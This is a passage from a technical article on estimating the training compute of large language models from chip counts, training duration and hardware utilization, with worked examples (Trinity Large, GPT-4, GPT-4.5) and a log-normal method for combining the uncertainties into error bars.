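| 2,048 | 5.54 minutes | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 3.09 minutes | 1.8 | 90% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 minutes | 2.7 | 69% |

In CoreWeave's own results, the last 4,096 GPUs added much less speed than the ones before, although the company tells customers that its system lets them speed up training without diminishing returns. Lower utilization may explain only part of the drop. The test measures the time the model takes to reach a target quality, so a run with a bigger batch on a bigger cluster may have to process more text to get there. A two-minute run is also much harder to divide efficiently among GPUs than a two-month one. NVIDIA reports that, in a different test of the same model, its software kept 98.5 percent of its speed per GPU when going from 256 to 1,024 GB300s.

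These results are a reason to lower the default utilization when a developer used far more chips than a model of that size needs, as a company in a hurry might. Otherwise, a large model on a large cluster can be as efficient as a small model on a small one, and later measurements of dense language models give little support for the 2022 guide's difference between 0.3 and 0.4.

### Why do mixture-of-experts models tend to be lower?

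A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of parameters, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so it needs roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. It still has to store all 671 billion, which takes many GPUs, so each GPU does less arithmetic per token than in a dense model. The step-time formula therefore gives a lower utilization unless communication and waiting time shrink in proportion.

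Mixture-of-experts models usually have lower utilization than dense models because their experts are on different GPUs. In every expert layer, each GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the right experts and collects the results, an exchange called all-to-all. The same exchange happens in the backward pass. NVIDIA describes this traffic as part of the critical path, which means that the calculation can't continue until it arrives. Once the exchange takes longer than the computation that can overlap with it, adding GPUs no longer makes training faster.

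According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active, traffic is proportional to the size of each token's representation times the number of experts the token visits. NVIDIA compressed the representation from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before sending it, which cut the traffic per expert to a quarter. It then sent each token to more experts, because that made the model more accurate. A more efficient design therefore doesn't necessarily raise utilization, since its developers can use the gain to improve the model instead.

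Small experts also mean small matrices, which reduce kernel efficiency. The developers of Trinity Large used four active experts per token, each three times as large as those in their smaller model, Trinity Mini, which used eight. They gave throughput as the reason.

Uneven demand causes further delays, because the other GPUs must wait for those that hold popular experts. The number of tokens each expert receives also changes from step to step, so until recently GPUs had to check repeatedly with the server's CPU to get the sizes of their next matrices. NVIDIA removed these checks for its 2026 benchmark runs and merged several small kernels, which together made DeepSeek-V3 more than 8 percent faster and GPT-OSS 20B, a small mixture-of-experts model, 93 percent faster. Running the all-to-all exchanges at the same time as computation from other microbatches made DeepSeek-V3 another 8 percent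 faster.

These changes helped NVIDIA reach 66 percent of the BF16 peak on 256 GB300s, so high utilization is possible with this architecture, though harder to achieve. Developers without NVIDIA's engineers have mostly done much worse.

#### Trinity Large, worked backwards

Trinity Large is a good test because Arcee and its partners disclosed nearly everything needed for the calculation. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give 400 billion parameters, 13 billion active, 17 trillion training tokens and a cluster of 2,048 B300s, the GB300's GPU in an ordinary server. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that pretraining took 33 days, and The Decoder reports the same duration and number of chips. Using the 2,250 TFLOP/s that Reflection took as the BF16 peak of its GB300s:

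- 6 × 13e9 parameters × 17e12 tokens = 1.33e24 FLOP
- 2,048 GPUs × 33 days × 86,400 seconds = 5.84e9 chip-seconds
- 5.84e9 chip-seconds × 2,250e12 FLOP/s = 1.31e25 FLOP at peak speed
- 1.33e24 ÷ 1.31e25 = 0.10

Utilization over the whole run was therefore about 10 percent. The operation count leaves out attention, which matters more than usual here because the model has so few active parameters. Three quarters of Trinity Large's layers attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens, and the rest attend to the whole sequence of up to 8,192. Counting attention by the PaLM convention adds as much as 29 percent to the operation count and raises utilization to as much as 13 percent. Using 2,500 TFLOP/s as the peak would lower the utilization figures from 10 and 13 percent to 9 and 12 percent.

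The number of tokens is also a little uncertain. *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (Sirovatka, 2026), a set of slides from a talk about the project, gives 20 trillion tokens and a duration of one month. According to the technical report, the team prepared 20 trillion tokens but trained on only 17 trillion. Using the larger number by mistake would raise the estimate by 18 percent, which is far too little to reach 30 percent utilization.

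A 0.3 default would have given 3.9e24 FLOP, three times the basic operation count and 2.3 times the count with attention. Beam, also a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same generation of chips, had a similar whole-run utilization of 13 or 14 percent. DeepSeek-V3's utilization was much higher, about 39 percent of the BF16 peak in steady running, on older chips and with software DeepSeek had written for them.

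Trinity Large's developers mention several reasons for a low rate. They were among the first to train a large model on B300s, and the GPUs kept developing faults until new firmware arrived. Early test versions of PyTorch also didn't fully support the chip, and some later ones were slower, so the team ran a binary search through the versions until it found one that worked well. According to Sirovatka's slides, one PyTorch upgrade reduced MFU by 10 percent and a later one made training about 5 percent faster. The slides also list the model's small matrices and its use of only 4 of 256 experts among the problems the team expected.

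It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the architecture and how much from new hardware, a small team and a tight schedule. All of these lower utilization, and they often occur together, since small companies with limited budgets have good reason to choose mixture-of-experts models. For a similar run by a similar developer, 10 to 20 percent is a better guess than 30 percent. For a company with DeepSeek's engineering skill, 30 to 40 percent of the BF16 peak remains plausible.

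### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The defaults come from pretraining, in which a model processes whole sequences at once. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate text, both in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and in synthetic-data generation, where an existing model writes or rewrites text for another model to train on. DatologyAI, which prepared Trinity Large's training data, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about half as many as the model was trained on.

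A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. In BF16, each parameter takes two bytes and needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip does one operation per byte read. A GB300 can do about 313 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it can use only about 0.3 percent of its peak speed when generating a single sequence.

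Chips reach higher utilization when they generate many sequences together, because each read of the parameters then serves all of them. For a dense model, about 94 sequences would be enough for 30 percent utilization if nothing else limited it. A mixture-of-experts model needs far more, since each token uses only some of the experts. With 4 of 256 experts active, as in Trinity Large, an average expert receives 1 token for every 64 sequences, so it would take about 6,000 sequences to use the expert parameters as efficiently.

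Other limits appear before that point. An attention-based model keeps a separate record of earlier tokens for each sequence and rereads it for every new token. This record grows with the sequence. *Nemotron 3 Super* uses Mamba layers in place of most attention layers partly because their state stays the same size. It reports that when many users' requests run together, all-to-all traffic between experts replaces memory speed as the main limit. Reading a long prompt is more efficient than generating text because the model processes all of the prompt's tokens at once.

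Some of the arithmetic also goes into text that is discarded. A model can predict several tokens ahead with a small extra component and then check all the predictions in one pass. When Nemotron 3 Super predicted seven tokens at a time, it accepted an average of 3.45 tokens per check, so about half of the checking was wasted. Generation was still faster because the model read its parameters less often. A count based on the finished text would miss the wasted operations that a counter on the chip would include.

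Measured utilization rates for reinforcement learning are rare, and Reflection's MFU figures for Beam leave that stage out. Beam's reinforcement learning took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, enough for 5.7e25 FLOP at peak speed. At 35 percent utilization, the total would be 2.0e25 FLOP, six times Beam's pretraining compute, while at 5 percent it would be 2.9e24, slightly less than pretraining. Reflection's disclosures about its GPUs don't show which rate is closer.

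The memory arithmetic suggests that a pretraining default will usually be too high for these stages. Most of Reflection's GPUs were generating attempts, and those training the model handled long sequences, for which Beam's MFU was already low. Utilization falls further when a model learns to use tools, because it has to wait for programs and tests to finish. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 21 kinds of task at once and ran generation and training independently so that neither had to stop for the other. This reduces the waiting, but memory speed still limits utilization.

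Counting operations is a better method when a developer reports how much text its models wrote. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on it takes. If a model with 13 billion active parameters had written DatologyAI's 8 trillion tokens, it would have used about 2.1e23 FLOP, or 16 percent of Trinity Large's pretraining count, excluding the compute for reading source documents. At a third of the pretraining run's utilization, the writing would have taken almost half as many GPU-hours as pretraining. An estimator who added those hours to the pretraining hours and applied the pretraining utilization to the total would count the writing at three times its true compute.

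## How uncertain are the chip count and the training time?

If the chip-hours of a training run are known, an estimate of its compute will usually be within a factor of two or three, even with a poor guess at utilization. For models from secretive companies, outsiders have to guess the chip-hours too, and that guess is usually less accurate than the one for utilization. When Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated the errors in their cost estimates for large models in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, they assumed a 90 percent chance that their figures for training chip-hours were accurate to within a factor of three. By comparison, if utilization lies between 0.3 and 0.5, as Epoch AI expects for large runs, guessing the middle of that range gives an error of at most a factor of 1.3.

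The order reverses when a developer publishes its GPU-hours, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. Utilization is then the main unknown.

### GPT-4, worked from leaks

OpenAI has not published the number of chips it used for GPT-4, the training time or the total compute. In July 2023 two analysts at SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote up what they had gathered "from many sources". The training figures that people usually attribute to that report are about 25,000 A100s, 90 to 100 days, and a utilization of 32 to 36 percent. Taking the middle of each range, and the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s:

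- 25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds = 2.05e11 chip-seconds
- 2.05e11 chip-seconds × 312e12 FLOP/s = 6.4e25 FLOP at peak speed
- 6.4e25 × 0.34 = 2.2e25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists GPT-4's training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP. Three of the four inputs to that estimate are leaks. The fourth, the chip's peak speed, comes from a public data sheet, but the choice of data sheet depends on the leaked chip type. OpenAI disclosed that training finished in August 2022, but that date doesn't show when it began.

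A year later, SemiAnalysis lowered its chip count by a fifth. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts GPT-4 at about 2.15e25 FLOP on roughly 20,000 A100s, still for 90 to 100 days. Because total compute is the same, the implied utilization rises from 34 to about 42 percent.

Someone probably calculated the leaked utilization range from the total compute, which perhaps came from an operation count, rather than measuring it. To produce 2.15e25 FLOP, 25,000 A100s would have to run at 32 percent of peak for 100 days or 35 percent for 90 days, which is almost exactly the leaked range. If the range was calculated this way, multiplying the leaked numbers together only returns the original total, and the close match with Epoch AI's figure confirms very little.

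Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of "Speculative", its lowest confidence grade, which allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction. It gives this grade because the inputs come from "secondhand reporting" that allows only a rough estimate of duration and hardware. Taken literally, the error range is too wide, because its upper end would be 6.5e26 FLOP, ten times what 25,000 A100s could have done in 95 days at full peak speed. On its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI marks the same estimate "Low-precision" and keeps "Speculative" for models about which it knows even less, such as Claude Opus 4.

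The leaked duration has since become a standard figure. More than two years after the leak, Lee (2025) still used 90 to 100 days in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

### What can go wrong with the chip count

Journalists and satellite images reveal clusters, but a training run may use only part of one. The largest developers divide their chips among research, training and serving users, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each use separately. When Elon Musk announced that xAI had finished pretraining Grok 3 with ten times the compute of Grok 2, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred "based on timing" that the company had used its Colossus cluster of about 100,000 H100s. That may well be right, but 100,000 is the size of the whole cluster, and the run may have used fewer chips.

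Chip counts that include spare machines slightly overstate training compute. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an openly documented 65-billion-parameter model trained on 60 servers, with four more held in reserve for hardware failures. Counting all 512 GPUs instead of the 480 in use would overstate the compute by 7 percent. Very large clusters need proportionally fewer spares. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates that 480 spare servers would be enough for a cluster of 125,000.

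The number of chips can also change during the run, and developers often report the maximum. Pretraining for *EngGPT2* took about 23 days on "a maximum of" 512 A100s. Multiplying these gives 283,000 GPU-hours, but the developers logged about 235,000, so the peak count overstates the work by 20 percent. The later stages used between 16 and 64 GPUs, apart from a 20-hour stage on up to 512. Assuming 512 GPUs for all 41 days of the project would double the GPU-hours.

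A single run can also span several sites. By 2024 companies were planning clusters of more than 300,000 GPUs, and Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that power supplies, permits and construction times were bringing training at one site close to its limits. For such a run, an estimator who counts only the chips at the best-known site will undercount, whereas most other mistakes lead to an overcount.

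Guessing the wrong chip causes the largest error. When a developer does not name its hardware, Epoch AI's staff infer it from the institution and the year, assuming for example that Google used whichever generation of its own TPU was current. This method is unreliable around the time a new generation comes out. NVIDIA released the H100 in September 2022, so a company training in early 2023 might have used either A100s or H100s, and the H100's peak 16-bit performance is 3.2 times the A100's.

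### What can go wrong with the training time

Release dates are a poor guide to training dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after it finished training. Counting from the start of training to the release would have more than tripled the estimated length of the run. When Cottier and colleagues did not know when a run ended, they assumed it ended 60 days before publication, which for GPT-4 would have been about five months too late.

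A published number of days may also cover something other than the whole run. Meta counted interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best-documented large models. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, and Epoch AI's article on hardware failures both give those 54 days as the length of the run. But 16,384 GPUs for 54 days is 21.2 million GPU-hours, and Meta's model card lists 30.84 million. An estimate based on the 54 days would be 31 percent too low.

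Experiments are a bigger problem when the only available figure is a budget or a total for a project. Developers train smaller versions first, abandon some runs and repeat others. Cottier and colleagues estimated that all the compute spent on developing a model comes to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence is thin but consistent enough to take seriously:

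- The smaller versions of GPT-3 took about 14 percent as much compute as the main one, which leaves out failed runs and other experiments.
- The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's 2022 replication of GPT-3, put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- The final run of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, used 37 percent of the project's energy. Dividing the whole project's energy or GPU-hours by nothing, as if they all belonged to the final model, would overstate its compute 2.7-fold.

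Whether the reported time includes post-training matters more than it used to. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models used to take about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, so the distinction hardly affected the total. Reasoning models changed that. For OpenAI's o-series, Epoch AI could only say that the additional training took between 1 and 30 percent of the base model's compute. Reflection spent more than twice as many GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for Beam as on pretraining. A report that a company "trained for three months" could refer to pretraining alone or to everything up to release, and journalists rarely ask which. There is also no agreement on whether to count the training of a larger model that wrote synthetic training text for a smaller one.

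### Matching the utilization rate to the time

Pauses cause a different kind of error, because it depends on the utilization rate as well. A whole-run rate averages over stoppages, so it belongs with calendar time, while a step-level rate belongs with running time. The two are related by:

whole-run utilization = step-level utilization × (running time ÷ calendar time)

OPT-175B shows how far apart the two times can be. Cottier and colleagues take 793.5 hours, or 33 days, from the developers' training logbook. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports a run, apparently the same one, that should have taken about 25 days at its measured MFU and in fact lasted about 57. Suppose that its chips averaged 40 percent of peak while they were training. Over 57 calendar days the average was then 23 percent, and an estimator can combine the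 numbers in four ways:

| Time used | Utilization used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 33 days running | 40% step-level | correct |
| 57 days calendar | 23% whole-run | correct |
| 57 days calendar | 40% step-level | 73% too high |
| 33 days running | 23% whole-run | 42% too low |

The estimator ignores stoppages in the third row and counts them twice in the fourth. The third-row mistake is more likely in practice, because leaked durations are nearly always calendar time, while most published utilization rates come from papers on training software and describe steady running. GPT-4's leaked utilization and duration do match if someone calculated the utilization by averaging the total compute over the full 90 to 100 days.

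### How much time do large runs lose?

Hardware failures are frequent and increase with the number of chips. According to the survey, BLOOM's training run on 384 GPUs had one or two GPU failures a week, and OPT-175B's run on 992 GPUs had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks. Llama 3.1 405B's run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days.

How much time this costs depends on how quickly training resumes. Developers save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, at regular intervals and go back to the last one after a failure. Epoch AI models the fraction of time lost as:

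L = c ÷ t + g × λ × t ÷ 2

Here c is the time to save a checkpoint, t is the interval between checkpoints, g is the number of GPUs, and λ is the failure rate per GPU. Saving more often raises the first term, and saving less often raises the second, because a failure wipes out half an interval of work on average. The loss is smallest when the interval is √(2c ÷ gλ). For Llama 3.1 405B, with 2.5 seconds per checkpoint and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, that interval is about four minutes and the loss is 2.1 percent.

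That formula leaves out the restart. Epoch AI separately estimates that reading a checkpoint back takes around five minutes. Over 419 failures, that adds 35 hours, or another 2.7 percent of the 54 days. The total of about 5 percent is consistent with Meta's statement that useful training took up more than 90 percent of the time, and it leaves some room for maintenance and slow recoveries.

ByteDance did even better with a system called ByteRobust. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that it kept 9,600 GPUs training for 97 percent of a three-month period, despite more than 38,000 explicit failures. Less experienced teams lose far more time. Only 77 percent of Beam's calendar time went into steps that Reflection kept, and OPT-175B was apparently idle or repeating work for about 40 percent of its 57 days. Confusing the two kinds of utilization therefore causes an error of a few percent for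 an experienced company and as much as a factor of 1.7 for a team on its first large run.

Larger clusters could change this. Patel and Nishball calculate that on 100,000 H100s, the first network link would fail after about 26 minutes, even if each link lasted five years on average. Each restart from a checkpoint could lose up to 229 GPU-days of work. They write that most leading labs now rebuild the lost state from the memory of other GPUs, which takes a few GPU-days, while many smaller firms still restart from storage. So it is reasonable to assume that a leading lab loses 3 to 10 percent of the time and a newcomer 10 to 40 percent.

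### Filling in what nobody reported

When a paper does not name the chip, Epoch AI's 2022 guide recommends using the average peak speed of the hardware in that year's publications. These are some of the values, in TFLOP/s:

| Year | FP32 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5.8 | 18.7 |
| 2018 | 9.4 | 110 |
| 2019 | 68 | 420 |
| 2020 | 58 | 420 |
| 2021 | 65 | 366 |

Epoch AI drew these averages from only 35 publications, and they are erratic. The FP32 value jumps sevenfold between 2018 and 2019, so moving a model's publication from December 2018 to January 2019 would multiply its estimated compute by seven. The FP16 value for 2019 is higher than the peak of the A100, which NVIDIA released in 2020. It equals the speed Google advertised for a four-chip TPU v3 board, so the table may mix boards with single chips. An estimator who knows anything about the developer will do better by guessing a specific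 chip.

Cottier and colleagues also filled in missing training times, using 33 days, the median of the known values among models published up to 2023. That is now too short for a leading model. Epoch AI found that training times for the most compute-intensive models grew about 1.5-fold a year, and Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 weeks and GPT-4 about 14. Two to four months is a better guess for a frontier pretraining run. If the true value is within that range, the geometric midpoint of 2.8 months is off by at most a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI allowed two to nine months in its projections to 2030, and the geometric midpoint of that range could be off by a factor of 2.1.

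When the chip count and training time are unknown, dividing the training cost by the hourly price of a chip gives the total chip-hours. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute this way, using its known cost and a cloud provider's prices. The estimate is only as precise as the cost figure. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on Anthropic's remark that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", ranges from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP.

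Estimators sometimes scale up from an earlier model instead. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up, and it warned that xAI's public statements were often vague. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3. H100s would have to average 53 percent of their BF16 peak to do even Grok 3's amount of computation in 246 million H100-hours, compared with 35 to 37 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. Training in FP8 could explain part of the difference, or one of the two estimates could be wrong.

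Chip-hours from a database also need checking, because they may have been calculated from the model's compute. Cottier and colleagues note that they can do this by dividing the compute by the speed the chips achieved. Anyone who puts such a figure back into the hardware formula will recover the original compute estimate and may mistake it for independent confirmation.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its chips or training time. Epoch AI said it had better evidence on the cluster and the duration than on the compute, and published these ranges, which run from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

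| Input | Low | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona: satellite images and an outside estimate |
| Days | 90 | 165 | training likely began in May and ended in September |

The chip range spans a factor of 2.5 and the duration range a factor of 1.8, compared with a factor of 1.7 for utilization between 0.3 and 0.5. Much of the uncertainty about duration comes from knowing only the months in which training started and ended. Based on the months alone, training could have lasted from 93 days (end of May to start of September) to 152 days (start of May to end of September).

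At 35% of peak BF16 performance, the low estimates of chip count and training time together give 1.1e26 FLOP, and the high estimates give 4.9e26. The geometric midpoints, about 63,000 chips and 122 days, give 2.3e26. These figures cover only the final run, because Epoch AI excluded OpenAI's earlier trial runs.

Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25, less than a third of the hardware-based midpoint. That figure was apparently inferred from benchmark scores, a method whose errors average a factor of 2.2 on models with known compute. The two estimates can agree if OpenAI used 40,000 chips for 90 days at about 21 percent utilization, which is believable for a company's first run at that scale. With the midpoint chip count and training time, utilization would have to be below 10 percent. Either the cluster was smaller or less busy than the middle of Epoch AI's ranges,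 or the benchmark method underestimated the model's compute. OpenAI has published nothing that settles which.

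## How do the separate uncertainties combine into error bars?

Epoch AI gives ranges for three uncertain inputs to GPT-4.5's training compute: the chip count, the training time and the utilization rate. The lowest plausible values (40,000 H100s, 90 days and a utilization of 0.2) give 6.2e25 FLOP. The highest (100,000 H100s, 165 days and 0.6) give 8.5e26, about 14 times as much. That range is too wide, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Epoch AI put a 10 percent chance on the chip count being below its low figure, and the same on the training time. If there is also a 5 percent chance that utilization was below 0.2, and the three errors are independent, the chance that all three inputs were that low is about 1 in 2,000.

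An error factor of k means that the true value has a 90 percent chance of lying between the estimate divided by k and the estimate multiplied by k. For example, if the estimate is 2e25 FLOP and the error factor is 2, the true value is probably between 1e25 and 4e25 FLOP.

### Why use a logarithmic scale?

Plus-or-minus percentages work badly for large errors because the lower bound can fall below zero. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions from training 5,227 AI models, gives an error of ±90 to 150 percent for models whose operation count and hardware both have to be guessed. An estimate of 100 tonnes with an error of ±120 percent would range from minus 20 to 220 tonnes.

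Ratios don't have this problem. Overestimating by a factor of three and underestimating by a factor of three are equally bad mistakes, although as percentages they are +200 and −67. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into equal distances, and it turns the hardware formula from a product into a sum:

ln C = ln N + ln L + ln H + ln U

Errors in a sum are easy to combine if each term follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. A quantity whose logarithm is normal is called log-normal. *Reducing Uncertainty in LCI*, the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's guide to estimating the emissions and materials behind a product, expects this shape because real quantities usually can't fall below zero, and because multiplying many effects tends to produce a log-normal distribution, just as adding them tends to produce a normal one. The agency admits that convenience is also part of the reason.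 *Uncertainties*, a help page for ecoinvent, a database used in the same field, says the log-normal is its most common choice because it rules out negative emissions, which a simulation would count as credits.

Utilization fits a log-normal curve least well because it can't exceed 1, but this hardly matters in practice. If utilization has a 90 percent chance of being between 0.2 and 0.6, a log-normal curve puts less than 0.1 percent of the probability above 1. A normal curve can cause more trouble because it extends below zero. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives utilization a central value of 35 percent and a 90 percent range of 10 to 60 percent, and argues that a normal curve suits it better because reported rates cluster between 20 and 50 percent. A normal curve that wide has about a 1 percent chance of producing a negative utilization.

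### The combination rule

Suppose that the logarithm of each input is normally distributed around the estimator's value, with a standard deviation of σᵢ, and that the errors are independent. The derivation takes three steps:

- Variances of independent errors add, so the variance of ln C is σ² = Σ σᵢ².
- A normal variable has a 90 percent chance of lying within 1.645 standard deviations of its center, so ln kᵢ = 1.645 σᵢ for each input and ln k = 1.645 σ for the total.
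- Multiplying the first equation by 1.645² gives (ln k)² = Σ (ln kᵢ)².

The error factor of the estimate is therefore:

ln k = √(Σ (ln kᵢ)²)

The same calculation works for any product of log-normal quantities. Slob (1994) published the formulas for use in risk assessment in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* and pointed out that they can be evaluated with a desk calculator.

For a range, the error factor kᵢ is the square root of the ratio of the high end to the low end. The estimate then has to use the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the two ends. For utilization between 0.2 and 0.6, the midpoint is about 0.35 and the error factor is √3, or about 1.73.

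The ranges must also cover the same probability before they can be combined. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so they cover 80 percent. Raising their factors to the power 1.28 converts them to 90 percent ranges, which increases the chip factor from 1.58 to 1.80 and the time factor from 1.35 to 1.48. Combining these with the utilization factor of 1.73 gives 2.4, so the hardware-based estimate of 2.3e26 FLOP has a 90 percent range of 9.3e25 to 5.6e26, with the top six times the bottom instead of 14 times.

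Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4e25 FLOP, is outside that range. However, the method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which implies a 90 percent error factor of about 5 if its errors are log-normal. Combining the errors of the two independent estimates by the same rule gives a 90 percent error factor of about 6 for the gap between them. The actual gap is a factor of 3.6, so the estimates don't contradict each other.

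### Which input should an estimator research first?

Take a developer that has named its chip and number format and given rough figures for the number of chips and the training time. The estimator might trust each figure to within a factor of 1.5 and have only the 0.2 to 0.6 range for utilization:

- Utilization: (ln 1.73)² = 0.302
- Chips: (ln 1.5)² = 0.164
- Time: (ln 1.5)² = 0.164
- Total: 0.630, whose square root is 0.794
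- k = e^0.794 = 2.2

Multiplying the three factors together would give 3.9, a range that covers the true value about 99.5 percent of the time instead of the intended 90 percent. Utilization contributes almost half of the total uncertainty, so it is the input to research first. Knowing it exactly would lower the combined factor to 1.8, compared with 2.0 for knowing the exact chip count.

In the second case, the developer is secretive. The estimator knows the chip count only to within a factor of 5 and the training time to within a factor of 3. The number format is also unknown, so the estimator knows the peak speed only to within a factor of 2. Utilization has the same range as before.

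| Input | Error factor | (ln kᵢ)² | Share of total | Combined factor if this input were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5 | 2.59 | 57% | 4.1 |
| Time | 3 | 1.21 | 26% | 6.3 |
| Number format | 2 | 0.48 | 10% | 7.6 |
| Utilization | 1.73 | 0.30 | 7% | 7.9 |

Combining the squared logarithms of the separate uncertainties gives an error factor of 8.5, whereas multiplying the extremes would give 52. Months of work on utilization could reduce the factor only to 7.9, because squaring gives the largest error most of the weight.

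Narrowing the largest uncertainty can reduce the combined error more than eliminating the smaller ones. If a satellite image narrowed the uncertainty in chip count from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2, the combined factor would fall to 4.8. Knowing the format and utilization exactly, with the chip count still uncertain by a factor of 5, would leave it at 7.0. Once the chip count is known to within a factor of 2, training duration becomes the largest unknown, and learning it exactly brings the combined factor down to 3.1. After that, it is worth the effort to determine the format and utilization.

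### What do Epoch AI's grades mean?

Epoch AI attaches one of three confidence grades to each record in its model database. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the database, the grades have stood for 90 percent confidence intervals since June 2024, so each one is an error factor:

| Grade | Error factor | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reported the compute, or everything needed to calculate it except utilization |
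| Likely | 10 | Something else is ambiguous as well, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 | The hardware and training time are themselves rough guesses |

The steps are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, at half an order of magnitude, one, and one and a half. Under the combination rule, the well-reported run above would be Confident, with a combined error factor of 2.2, and the secretive developer's run would be Likely, with a factor of 8.5. An estimate becomes Speculative only when its inputs are extremely uncertain. Even error factors of 10 for chips, 5 for time, 4 for peak speed and 2 for utilization combine to only about 25.

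A model's confidence grade can understate how certain its compute estimate is, because it reflects the least certain of training compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with well-documented compute and an unknown dataset size could therefore get a low grade. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that the charts mark Speculative models with a question mark, and that some models get this grade because their developers disclose only "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

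The grade can also depend on where the estimator puts the central value. Epoch AI gives MedBERT, with its fourfold uncertainty over format and tensor cores, as an example of a Likely estimate. An estimate at the geometric midpoint of that range would have an error factor of 2, and including a factor of 1.73 for utilization would raise it only to 2.4, which is within the limit for Confident. An estimate at one end of the range could be off by the full factor of four.

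#### Does an unknown utilization rate really fit within a factor of three?

Epoch AI rates an estimate that lacks only the utilization rate as Confident because it expects that rate to be between 0.3 and 0.5, but measured rates vary more widely. A log-normal curve fitted to the utilization rates of the 608 NVIDIA research jobs that Pedersen and colleagues collected (mean 25.1 percent, standard deviation 10.9 points) has a median of 23 percent and an error factor of 2.0.

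The Confident grade narrowly passes this test. With a default of 0.35, the estimate is within a factor of three of the truth if real utilization was above 11.7 percent, as it was for about 95 percent of the jobs on that curve. With a default of 0.4, the estimate is that close for about 91 percent of them. Nearly all the misses would be overestimates, because the typical job ran well below the default. The estimate for Trinity Large would also miss at 0.35, since its utilization was about 10 percent by the simplest count.

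Some of that spread comes from faulty counting rather than real differences between jobs. The chips' own activity counters gave almost the same mean, 25.0 percent, but a standard deviation of 8.3 points. That corresponds to an error factor of 1.7, about the same as for the range of 0.2 to 0.6. For jobs like these, the range is about the right width but is centered too high, since its geometric midpoint is 35 percent and the counters' median was about 24 percent.

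Published utilization rates are also inexact. Epoch AI treats an estimate as unambiguous when the developer reports the chips, time, format and utilization. In the NVIDIA data, however, the reported MFU differed from the counters by an average of 6.2 percentage points, a quarter of the mean, and by more than 20 points in 6.7 percent of jobs. Estimates that use a published rate should still allow for some error in it, especially if the model has an unusual architecture whose operations the training software may miscount.

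### When errors move together

The combination rule assumes that a mistake about one input tells the estimator nothing about the others. If two errors have a correlation of r, between −1 and 1, the formula gains a term:

(ln k)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + 2r × ln k₁ × ln k₂

When r is 1, the formula reduces to multiplying the two factors, so multiplying the extremes is correct only for errors that always go in the same direction. When r is negative, the errors partly cancel.

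Errors in chip count and utilization tend to partly offset each other, because a cluster usually loses efficiency as it grows. In MegaScale's tests with a fixed batch, utilization was roughly proportional to N^-0.1, where N is the number of chips. If the true cluster is five times as large as the estimator thought, its utilization is therefore about 15 percent lower, and the compute is 4.3 times as high instead of five. For the secretive developer, this reduces the combined factor from 8.5 to 7.5. The effect is small unless the developer used far more chips than the model needed.

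Uncertainties in run length and whole-run utilization can cancel completely. Including stoppages in the length of a run, as with OPT-175B's 57 days instead of 33, lowers the utilization rate by the same factor, so the compute estimate stays the same. Uncertainty about time affects the estimate only if it concerns how long the chips were actually training. An estimator who treats calendar time and whole-run utilization as independent will therefore make the error bar too wide.

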